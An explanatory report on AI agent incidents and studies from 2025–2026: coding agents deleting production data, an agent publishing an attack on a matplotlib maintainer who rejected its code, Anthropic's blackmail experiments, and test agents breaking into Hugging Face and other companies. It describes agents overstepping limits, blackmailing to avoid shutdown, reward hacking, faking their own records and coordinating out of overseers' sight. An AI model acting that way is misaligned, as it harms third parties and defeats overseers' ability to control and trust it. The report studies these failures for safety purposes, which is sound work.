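Unlike the others, OpenHands asks the user before it continues. It completed slightly more tasks than they did, although the researchers excluded its runs that timed out. The percentages are higher than they would be in everyday use, because the tasks were designed to tempt the agents and the products ran with their permission checks switched off. The automatic scoring was also somewhat harsh. People who rechecked a sample of 50 runs agreed with about three quarters of the problems it flagged.

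Other benchmarks also show that an agent can overstep while completing its task. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test in which 66% of 6,560 runs both completed the task and met a preset definition of unsafe behaviour.

Failures in real sessions are usually much less serious. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done, and found 16,118. In 38% of these episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction, in 10% it had gone beyond the request, and in 23% it had misreported its own work (an episode could count in more than one group). About 90% led only to extra effort or lost trust for the developer. Eleven caused damage that was hard to reverse, or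 about one for every 1,900 sessions.

That last figure is uncertain because a language model graded the damage and matched human experts only 64% of the time, and because the method misses any deletion that no developer complained about in the chat. The rate also depends on supervision. Where the logs show how a problem ended, the agent had usually corrected it only after the developer objected, so agents working unattended might do more lasting damage.

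Newer models have not improved steadily. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. In one internal case, described in eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, a user approved removing three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and force-deleted the work on them. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, released that September, drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Tests have also found more serious recklessness, in models that broke into outside companies.

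### What a rare deletion costs

Suppose an agent saves a company $20 of a programmer's time on each task, but one task in 10,000 ends in a permanent deletion that costs $500,000. The expected loss per task is

$500,000 × 1/10,000 = $50,

so the company loses $30 on average each time it uses the agent. It probably won't notice. Over 1,000 tasks it has about a 90% chance of seeing no deletion at all, and it will have saved $20,000.

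A backup reduces the cost of a deletion. If the backup works 98% of the time, restoring the data costs $10,000 in lost business, and a failed backup costs $500,000, an average deletion costs 0.98 × $10,000 + 0.02 × $500,000 = $19,800. An approval step makes a deletion less likely. It might catch nine in ten bad commands and take $1 of someone's time per task.

| Protection | Expected loss per task | Cost of approval | Average gain or loss |
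|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50.00 | $0 | −$30.00 |
| Approval only | $5.00 | $1 | +$14.00 |
| Backup only | $1.98 | $0 | +$18.02 |
| Both | $0.20 | $1 | +$18.80 |

With these invented figures, the backup provides most of the benefit, and adding approval gains only another 78 cents. Approval matters more for acts that no backup can reverse, such as publishing private records. It becomes less useful if the agent asks so often that people approve requests without reading them.

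An average can understate the danger to a small company, because a single $500,000 loss could put it out of business before it sees the later savings. It also leaves out anyone who is harmed without sharing in the savings, such as the rental firms that had no bookings on Saturday morning.

Both companies recovered their data from something the agent could not destroy. Kaya and colleagues note the same pattern in a third case. In February 2026 an agent deleted DataTalks.Club's database and its automated snapshots, and Amazon's support staff restored the data from an internal copy. Other victims have been less lucky. In October 2026 an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished season of television weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

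### Bad judgement or bad permissions

One explanation is that the model behaved recklessly. At PocketOS it searched for a credential nobody had given it, used it for something unrelated to its intended purpose, and deleted something it had not identified. A careful engineer with the same access would have asked first. Crane had chosen one of the most capable models on sale and given it explicit safety rules, so it would be unfair to say he should have bought a better one.

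The other is that these were ordinary failures of permissions and backups, the kind that human mistakes also expose. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, begun by sungkhum, a commenter wrote that customers would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway. Railway's chief executive told him that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", and Masad had written much the same about Replit's deletion.

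The measurements support both diagnoses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, a difference that can't be due to the model. Yet within Claude Code, it overstepped more than twice as often as either of the other two models. Written rules help less reliably. When Qu and colleagues removed a statement of what the agent was allowed to do, Sonnet's rate in Claude Code rose from 3.9% to 15.8% on a small set of tasks. For GLM-4.6, the effect shrank from 17 percentage points to under 3 on a larger, more varied set.

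Permissions have limits too, because an agent that maintains a database has to be able to change it. Kaya and colleagues gave agents the restricted accounts that database vendors recommend. These accounts stopped agents from deleting whole tables on most systems but still let them delete individual rows. On four of the eight systems tested, they hardly changed the loss of original records. Some of those deletions followed instructions that the researchers had planted in the data. Basic backups did better, and when the researchers ran a fixed set of 22 mistakes by script on four common databases, the vendors' minimum backup setup recovered every protected record.

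Fixing permissions and backups is a higher priority for a company than improving the model's judgement, because the company can check before an accident that a staging token doesn't open the live database and that last night's backup restores. It has no comparable way to check what an agent will do the next time a credential doesn't match.

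## An agent that published an attack on a volunteer who rejected its code

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on a software project, rejected code from an agent that used the name MJ Rathbun. Rejection is as ordinary an obstacle for a coding agent as a mismatched credential, but this agent researched Shambaugh and published a post attacking his character. It described the post as a counterattack, whereas the agents that deleted databases left no sign that they meant to hurt anyone. It is harder to establish whether a person told the agent to write the post.

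### The rejected code and the post

Shambaugh helps to maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions, so the project required a human who understood the code to take part in every change. The agent, Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, which had come out about two weeks earlier. OpenClaw is free software that lets people set up agents on their own computers and leave them to work with little oversight.

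On 10 February the agent proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent. The copy of its proposal in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* lists a best-case time saving of 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 millionths of a second. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project had reserved the task for people. Willison (2026) noted in *12th February 2026* that the task was labelled "Good first issue". In his follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that such tasks exist to teach newcomers, and that he spent longer describing this one than he would have spent making the change himself.

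In a post of about 1,100 words, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and guarding a "little fiefdom". Its main factual argument was that he was a hypocrite, because the project had accepted his 25% speed-up but refused the agent's 36% one. The agent had taken the 36% figure from benchmarks in the task description, which Shambaugh had run himself. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the machine to justify the change, whoever submitted it.

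A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), logs what the agent did. The agent searched GitHub, the site that hosts the project, for Shambaugh's past contributions, then wrote and published the "scathing" post and linked to it under the rejected code. It listed "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons. It planned to watch for a response, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document further incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

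About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked only to its post. This is a rough count by an interested party, but it suggests the post persuaded people. Shambaugh was well placed to limit the damage because he already knew the author was an AI agent and had time to publish his own account quickly. The news site Ars Technica then attributed invented quotes to him in an article about the affair. It later admitted they came from an AI tool, and the reporter apologised.

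### How much the agent chose for itself

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. They had told the agent to set up scheduled jobs that looked for projects, submitted code and checked for mentions of the agent on GitHub. Their own messages were mostly short, such as "Respond how you want". They denied asking for the attack or reading it before publication. They said that when the agent reported negative feedback, they told it to act more professionally.

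The operator also published SOUL.md, the file of standing instructions that the agent read at the start of each session. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, to push back when necessary and not to let humans or AI intimidate it. It did not instruct the agent to research or attack anyone. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file looked, because it contained none of the usual tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards.

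It isn't certain who wrote every line of the file. Like OpenClaw's default version, it invited the agent to rewrite it. The operator says they don't know when some lines, including "Don't stand down", were added or changed, but suspects it was after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If so, the agent may have written part of the character it then acted out. But the operator chose to let the agent edit its own instructions without keeping track of the changes.

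Activity records provide some independent evidence. In the third part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the account was active at regular intervals for 59 hours, day and night, and published the attack eight hours in. He considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence about who had the idea. In terms of odds,

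odds of no order, after seeing the pattern = odds before × P(pattern | no order) / P(pattern | order).

An agent works through the night in either case, and an order takes only one short message, so the two probabilities are nearly equal and the odds hardly change.

The agent's account doesn't settle the matter either. Its log contains no order, but a model can leave things out of a log as well as invent them. In a later comment, the agent wrote that it had deployed itself, and also that its operator had told it after the incident not to waste effort arguing with maintainers. Shambaugh thought the comment was too confused to rely on.

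A complete record of the operator's messages and every version of SOUL.md would be much better evidence. Shambaugh asked for the file's history. But the operator has since deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). One reader, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt.

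The agent probably wrote the attack unprompted, though the available evidence can't rule out a hidden order from its operator. The operator has a motive to blame the agent, but admitted to barely supervising it and leaving it running for six days after the attack. Someone inventing an alibi could have chosen a more flattering one. The agent's published instructions also make the attack unsurprising, because they told it not to back down, and a model trained on internet text has had many examples of people writing furious posts after a project rejected their work. Shambaugh himself believes that the agent probably acted without being told to.

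### Harassment by a person or harm by a system

This case counts as harm from a system's own decision if the agent, rather than its operator, chose to publish the attack. The answer differs across three versions of the operator's role.

| What the operator did | Who selected the attack? | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to attack Shambaugh | The operator | Harassment by a person, with an agent as the tool |
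| Told it to retaliate against anyone who blocked it | The operator chose the kind of act, the agent the target and the content | Mixed, but mainly misuse |
| Gave it a combative character and left it alone | The agent | Harm by a system, with a careless deployer |

Shambaugh argues that whether a person ordered the attack matters less than people think. If someone did, harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. If nobody did, software attacked a human who stood in its way. He is right that the damage to him is the same either way, but the remedies differ. A model's refusal to write the post would help against a malicious operator, and so would the threat of punishment. A careless operator can't be deterred at the moment of the attack, because they don't know it is happening. Requiring a person's approval before an agent publishes anything about a named individual would help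 with a careless operator but not with a malicious one.

Chatbots may refuse to write such attacks less reliably than Shambaugh suggests. He writes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse if used through their own websites. A commenter on his blog replied that nobody would explicitly ask for a manipulative attack, and that a request for an emotional piece against discrimination would probably succeed. The agent did frame its post as a complaint about discrimination.

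If the agent chose the attack, the case fits Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment better than their definition of a mistake. The text that Rathbun produced described the post as a "takedown" of a named man. Factual errors don't fully explain the attack, even though calling out unfair treatment is an accepted human practice. Shambaugh found invented details in the post, but correcting the errors would have removed only the charge of hypocrisy. The speculation about his insecurity was not a factual error, and his closing a contribution gave the agent no reason to research his past.

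### The models that blackmailed an executive

Researchers had already seen AI models choose to harm a person in simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as agents in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model manages a company's email and has the goal of serving American industrial interests. The emails show that an executive, who supports a change of strategy, plans to shut the model down that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. The model could email him a threat to expose the affair, though no one tells it to use this information.

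Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers then varied the scenario to find the cause. Either a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its goal and the company's new direction could produce harmful behaviour on its own, and without either the models behaved as they should. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal information reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. In a still more artificial scenario, most of the models would cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die.

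Another version asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being evaluated. This difference makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting, because a model that was only playing along with a test should have blackmailed more often when it recognised one. However, the researchers did not assign the belief, so whatever led the model to write that the scenario was real may also have made blackmail more likely. Even the higher rate was well below 96%, so having to consider the question probably changed the model's behaviour as well. Models' beliefs about being tested also make other safety tests harder to interpret.

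These rates are for models from the first half of 2025. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on four models. It used two methods of prompting them to reason and ran each combination three times, for 48 runs in total. No model carried out the harmful act. Some of the blackmail runs hit a length limit before the model finished, but in each of those the model was already refusing.

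That is a large improvement, but each model had only six blackmail runs. By the calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars, a model with no blackmail in six runs could still have a true rate of up to about 39%. Pooling all 24 runs, and assuming the models share one rate, lowers that limit to about 12%. The result therefore rules out a rate near the old 96%, but the models might still blackmail occasionally.

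The scenarios were also public by then. Later models may have been trained on descriptions of them, or developers may have trained the models specifically to refuse in them. In either case, the models could refuse in these scenarios but not in unfamiliar ones. *Narration-of-Thought* itself calls for harder and less public scenarios.

### Whether the blackmail scenario was too contrived

Shambaugh points out that Anthropic called its own scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. The researchers had put the executive's secret where the model would find it, set a deadline and left few other ways to stop the shutdown. A critic can say that such a test measures how a model completes a story with an obvious next step, and that real work is seldom like that.

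The matplotlib case is a partial answer to this objection. After an ordinary refusal from a maintainer, the agent looked him up and used what it found to put pressure on him. No researcher had arranged the situation. The agent had easy alternatives, such as moving on to another project or asking a different maintainer to look again. After publishing the attack, it listed an appeal to the maintainers as a possible next step. So if the agent acted without orders, a model can attack someone even when it has other options.

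Differences between the two cases limit the comparison. Rathbun faced no shutdown and had no secret to exploit. It published its accusations at once instead of threatening to, so the act was an attempt to shame Shambaugh rather than to blackmail him. The operator had also given it a far more belligerent character than most companies would choose, while the test scenario contained no such instructions. If the operator ordered the attack, despite denying it, the case offers no support for the experiments.

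A single incident also can't show how common such behaviour is. The expected number of attacks in a month is

N × s × a,

where N is the number of agents, s is how often each one meets such an obstacle in a month, and a is the probability that it responds with an attack. Anthropic estimated the equivalent of a for a few situations that it had designed to make harm likely. Nobody has good figures for a or s in ordinary use, but N may be large, since Shambaugh writes that people had already put the free software on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. If 100,000 agents each met one rejection a month, and one rejection in 10,000 provoked an attack, there would be ten attacks a month. A test with 24 runs would almost certainly miss a rate that low.

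At least one other agent has complained publicly about volunteers who ruled against it. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that wrote several blog posts complaining about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it. Complaining about a ban is much milder than researching an opponent's past.

### Finding the agent's owner

Shambaugh could read everything the agent published but couldn't find out who was running it. He had to publicly ask the operator to come forward, and he asked anyone who did to prove they ran the agent by posting an agreed code from one of its accounts. No AI company could simply switch the agent off, because it ran on the operator's own setup and, according to The Decoder, rotated between models from different providers so that no single provider could see everything it was doing.

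According to *Who Owns This Agent?*, an agent's owner is hard to identify because the evidence is split between the victim and the vendor, the company that hosts the model. The victim sees what the agent does but not which model is behind it. The vendor can link every request to a customer's account but can't see what the agent does with the replies. The paper proposes a four-step method to link the two sets of evidence using a canary, a distinctive signal hidden in something the agent will read.

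1. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, prepares a set of possible signals and secretly picks some of them.
2. It places those signals where the agent will read them, and notes the time.
3. It sends the signals and a narrow time window to the vendor.
4. The vendor searches its logs for requests that contain enough of the signals, and identifies the session and account they came from.

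The vendor can then warn the customer or suspend the account. It would hand over the customer's details only through the proper legal process.

If an operator isn't trying to hide, the signal can be a made-up reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19. Six random letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations (36⁶), so an exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. An operator who wants to avoid detection can run incoming text through a program that rewords it or strips out odd strings. For these operators, the scheme uses the meaning of the content as the signal, for example a particular combination of subject, page type, layout and style on a website. The agent needs this information to do its job, so an operator can't remove it without making the agent much less useful.

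Each of these features is common on its own, and the scheme depends on combining them. Suppose an unrelated session has a one in ten chance of containing any given feature, and the chances are independent. With M sessions in the time window and k features, the expected number of false matches is

M × (1/10)ᵏ.

For 50,000 sessions, two features would produce 500 false matches, while six would produce 0.05. Real features are often correlated, so a vendor would need more of them than this calculation suggests. Narrowing the window also helps because it reduces M.

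The researchers report that reference codes gave near-perfect detection when the operator didn't try to evade it, and that signals based on meaning held up against attempts to disguise them. They also found that a vendor could search its logs at the scale of a large commercial service. These results show that the search works if vendors keep the logs and answer requests honestly, and if the authority can get the signal in front of the agent. The scheme can't trace an agent whose model runs entirely on the operator's own hardware, because no vendor has a record of it. This limitation will matter more as freely downloadable models improve, since a malicious operator could switch to one.

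The method would probably have worked fairly well in Rathbun's case. The agent regularly checked for mentions of itself on GitHub, so a comment containing a code would have reached it. Because the agent rotated between providers, the authority would have had to ask several vendors, but a match at any one of them could have been enough. The public setting is a bigger problem, because once the story had spread, other people's AI tools were reading the same pages, and a search for the code would have returned their accounts too. The authority would have done better to place the code somewhere only Rathbun was likely to look, such as a reply to one of its contributions to an obscure project.

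The same logs might also show whether the operator ordered the attack. A model can act on an order only if the order is in the text it receives, and vendors in the scheme record that text along with the replies. The operator probably destroyed their own copy of the conversation by deleting the agent's machines. Any vendor's copy would last only as long as that vendor keeps its logs.

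## AI models under test that broke into outside companies

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own models had broken into outside companies. The evidence about who chose the targets is much better than in Rathbun's case, because each developer was running its own models and kept transcripts of what they read, wrote and did. Both companies were testing how well the models could hack, and had told them to attack test programs and fictional businesses. No person told a model to attack a real company.

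Developers run these tests before a release to learn how much damage a model could do if someone misused it. In the usual format, called capture the flag, the tester hides a piece of secret text (the flag) on a target computer, and the model has to break in and find it. Testers switch off some safeguards, because they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. The tests are safe only if the model is isolated from real systems, and in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases that isolation failed.

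### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must capture a flag by using a particular software flaw. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the attack to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

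OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that its public products have, and the monitors that read models' written reasoning did not cover the tests. When OpenAI later added ChatGPT's usual software and instructions to the test, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

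| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents, although OpenAI had not enabled contact between them |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new shared message board |
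| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI could have found out much earlier. The team that saw the messages in May did not convey their significance to the managers who handled the July outage. Those managers had the affected system rebuilt, which happened to erase the agents' first message board, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

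*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of what the agents did. Two of the three researchers work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the other is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers. According to Agentpedia's summary of the company's statement, Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that there was no evidence of tampering with the public models. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

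### An attack that could not improve the score

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents in the attack had a goal other than stealing the test answers, because they already had a way to produce them. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved in the required way, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating.

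The agents therefore looked for ways to fool the grader, and attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how the grader worked. An automated count found that 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour had mentioned wanting access to the grader or information about it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier for full marks, so the attack gained them nothing.

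Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The score is a proxy objective, like the cost label in the hospital algorithm, but here the system searched for ways to exploit it. Training may have encouraged this. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that the training reinforced some of it.

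The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The faked entries they found were small tests meant for the automatic grader, but such entries could mislead a human investigator just as easily.

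### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had found three incidents by the next day and disclosed them publicly on 30 July. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything.

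The search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, was discovered in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

In all four incidents, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic and Irregular, which built the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the connection. The prompt also did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. The models had been through their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring used on the released versions. In each run, a single agent worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

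| Model | What it did | Who was affected | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software | 15 systems that installed it, including one whose owner's live database the model then entered | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | The company and its users, whose records it downloaded and altered | It lost access |
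| Internal research model | Attacked neighbouring systems after its own target shut down, and got into one | An unrelated company | It recognised that the company was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a system after it failed to abort its task | An unrelated organisation and one person whose information it read | It used up its budget |

The damage from the malicious package could have been much worse. PyPI removed it within an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them.

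Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked a company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. METR (2026) found no evidence of such attacks in an initial scan of its own tests.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and carries out its commands. Anthropic argued that Claude had been told there was no internet and had repeatedly written that the systems it reached were simulated. If Claude's processing really represented those systems as simulated, the attacks were mistakes in this report's sense. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

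Anthropic changed its mind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. It now describes the behaviour as misaligned and identifies two problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model's reasoning is biased when it interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. A model is reckless when it keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm.

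To measure the bias, the researchers took each result that Mythos 5 had received from its tools during the incident and showed it to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged about 1% that way. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it dismissed them as scripted actors in the exercise. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the copies had to say whether each result looked real, while the original model could leave that unaddressed, as it did for 27% of the results. But it had described the other 72% as part of a simulation.

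The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after the model decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. When it published the package more than a thousand actions later, the share was close to zero, although by then it had seen much more evidence that it was on the real internet.

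Opus 4.7 was more clearly reckless, because it wrote that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. When the researchers asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time. But when they asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live systems, it always admitted that it had none. It had the information to reach this answer on its own, yet in reruns of key moments it questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

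### Testing a stated belief with edited transcripts

A model that writes "this is a simulation" before attacking might be attacking because it believes that, or it might have attacked regardless of what it believed. Anthropic tried to distinguish between these explanations.

1. The researchers chose a point in the transcript shortly before a harmful act.
2. They edited what the model had just read, to make the system look more real or more simulated.
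3. They let the model continue from there, many times over.
4. They compared how often it wrote that the system might be real with how often it carried on.

If Mythos 5 was attacking because it took the system for a simulation, evidence that the system was real should have made it attack less often. At the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, such evidence raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, roughly as often as before. At least some of those reruns must have included both the doubt and the action:

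P(doubt and action) ≥ 0.88 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.33.

In at least a third of the reruns, then, the model wrote that the target might be real and went ahead regardless.

When the researchers added a line stating outright that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went on to publish the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Being told that the target was real therefore changed its behavior, but it needed far too much proof before it would stop. As with the Cruise car, a small chance of serious harm should have been enough to make it wait. When the model acknowledged such a chance and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of cases. In 56%, it retracted the acknowledgment and insisted that everything was simulated.

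The model's stated confidence also depended on who would read the answer. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told its answer was a private note, and 13% otherwise. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak hints of doubts it had not written down, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

The other two models responded to different edits. More evidence that the company was real barely changed Opus 4.7's behaviour, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which it engaged with the company's site from 69% to 23%. Most of the remaining engagement was only reading. The internal research model had stopped after recognising a real company, but this was less reassuring than it first seemed. When researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It quit much more often when it had a command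 for ending a broken task without penalty, doing so in every rerun soon after its target shut down.

An explicit reminder of which systems were in scope worked well at first, but its effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in its context, and in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

Each rerun in these experiments starts from a transcript in which the model has already been misbehaving. Language models tend to continue the behavior already in a transcript, so the attack rates are hard to interpret on their own. Comparisons between edits are more reliable, because every version starts from the same history.

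### How often the behaviour recurs

To avoid this weakness, Anthropic also built simulated tests that start from scratch. In one, the model gets a capture-the-flag task that it can't complete without going outside the permitted systems. Severely harmful actions in this test include breaking into a third party's system, planting malicious software or deceiving a person. In another, models doing ordinary programming work can finish only by trying to escape their sandbox, the isolated environment they run in.

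| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 behaved by far the worst on the hacking task. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the two newest models, did much better, but their rates of harmful behaviour, about 30%, are no lower than those of most older models. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company four times, had a rate of 22%. The results don't show a steady decline in harmful behaviour from one generation to the next, though the decline is clearer for attempts to leave the sandbox.

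The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another AI model ran the simulation and was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model also wrote, correctly, that its surroundings or the people in them were fake. In the blackmail experiments, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 did more harm when it wrote that the situation was real. A model that attacks only simulated systems would be harmless if it could reliably recognise them, but in the real incidents models got this wrong, sometimes for hours.

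Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's behaviour, but one decision by its staff probably contributed. The company had trained two versions of the model, one of them partly on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other version because employees found it more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference. It now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of the impossible tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The model chose to publish the package, but the people who dropped training that would have made such a choice less likely are partly at fault.

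### Companies that investigate their own models

Anthropic supplied the transcripts, designed the experiments and decided what to publish. It relied heavily on language models to grade the results and could not check all of the grades by hand. The July account is a reason for caution about companies' investigations of their own models. Within a week of finding the incidents, Anthropic published an explanation that favoured its model, which it then had to retract. The September assessment is more credible on its main point, because that point goes against Anthropic's interests. Outside confirmation is more important for its reassuring claims, such as the claim that these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use.

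METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks. It can interview employees and see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic also gave METR's researchers the same kind of access to internal systems that its employees have.

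A METR review published that month covers a different subject, Anthropic's August report on the risks from its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on balance that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The review can't confirm or refute Anthropic's explanation of the break-ins.

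The outside investigation at OpenAI went deeper but also had limits. The investigators spent six days at the company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their own report gives the starting date as 26 June, but nearly all their data came from that week, so it left out most of the earlier warning signs and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also couldn't run the prototype themselves. Because there was too much text to read, they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the attacking agents' point of view, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

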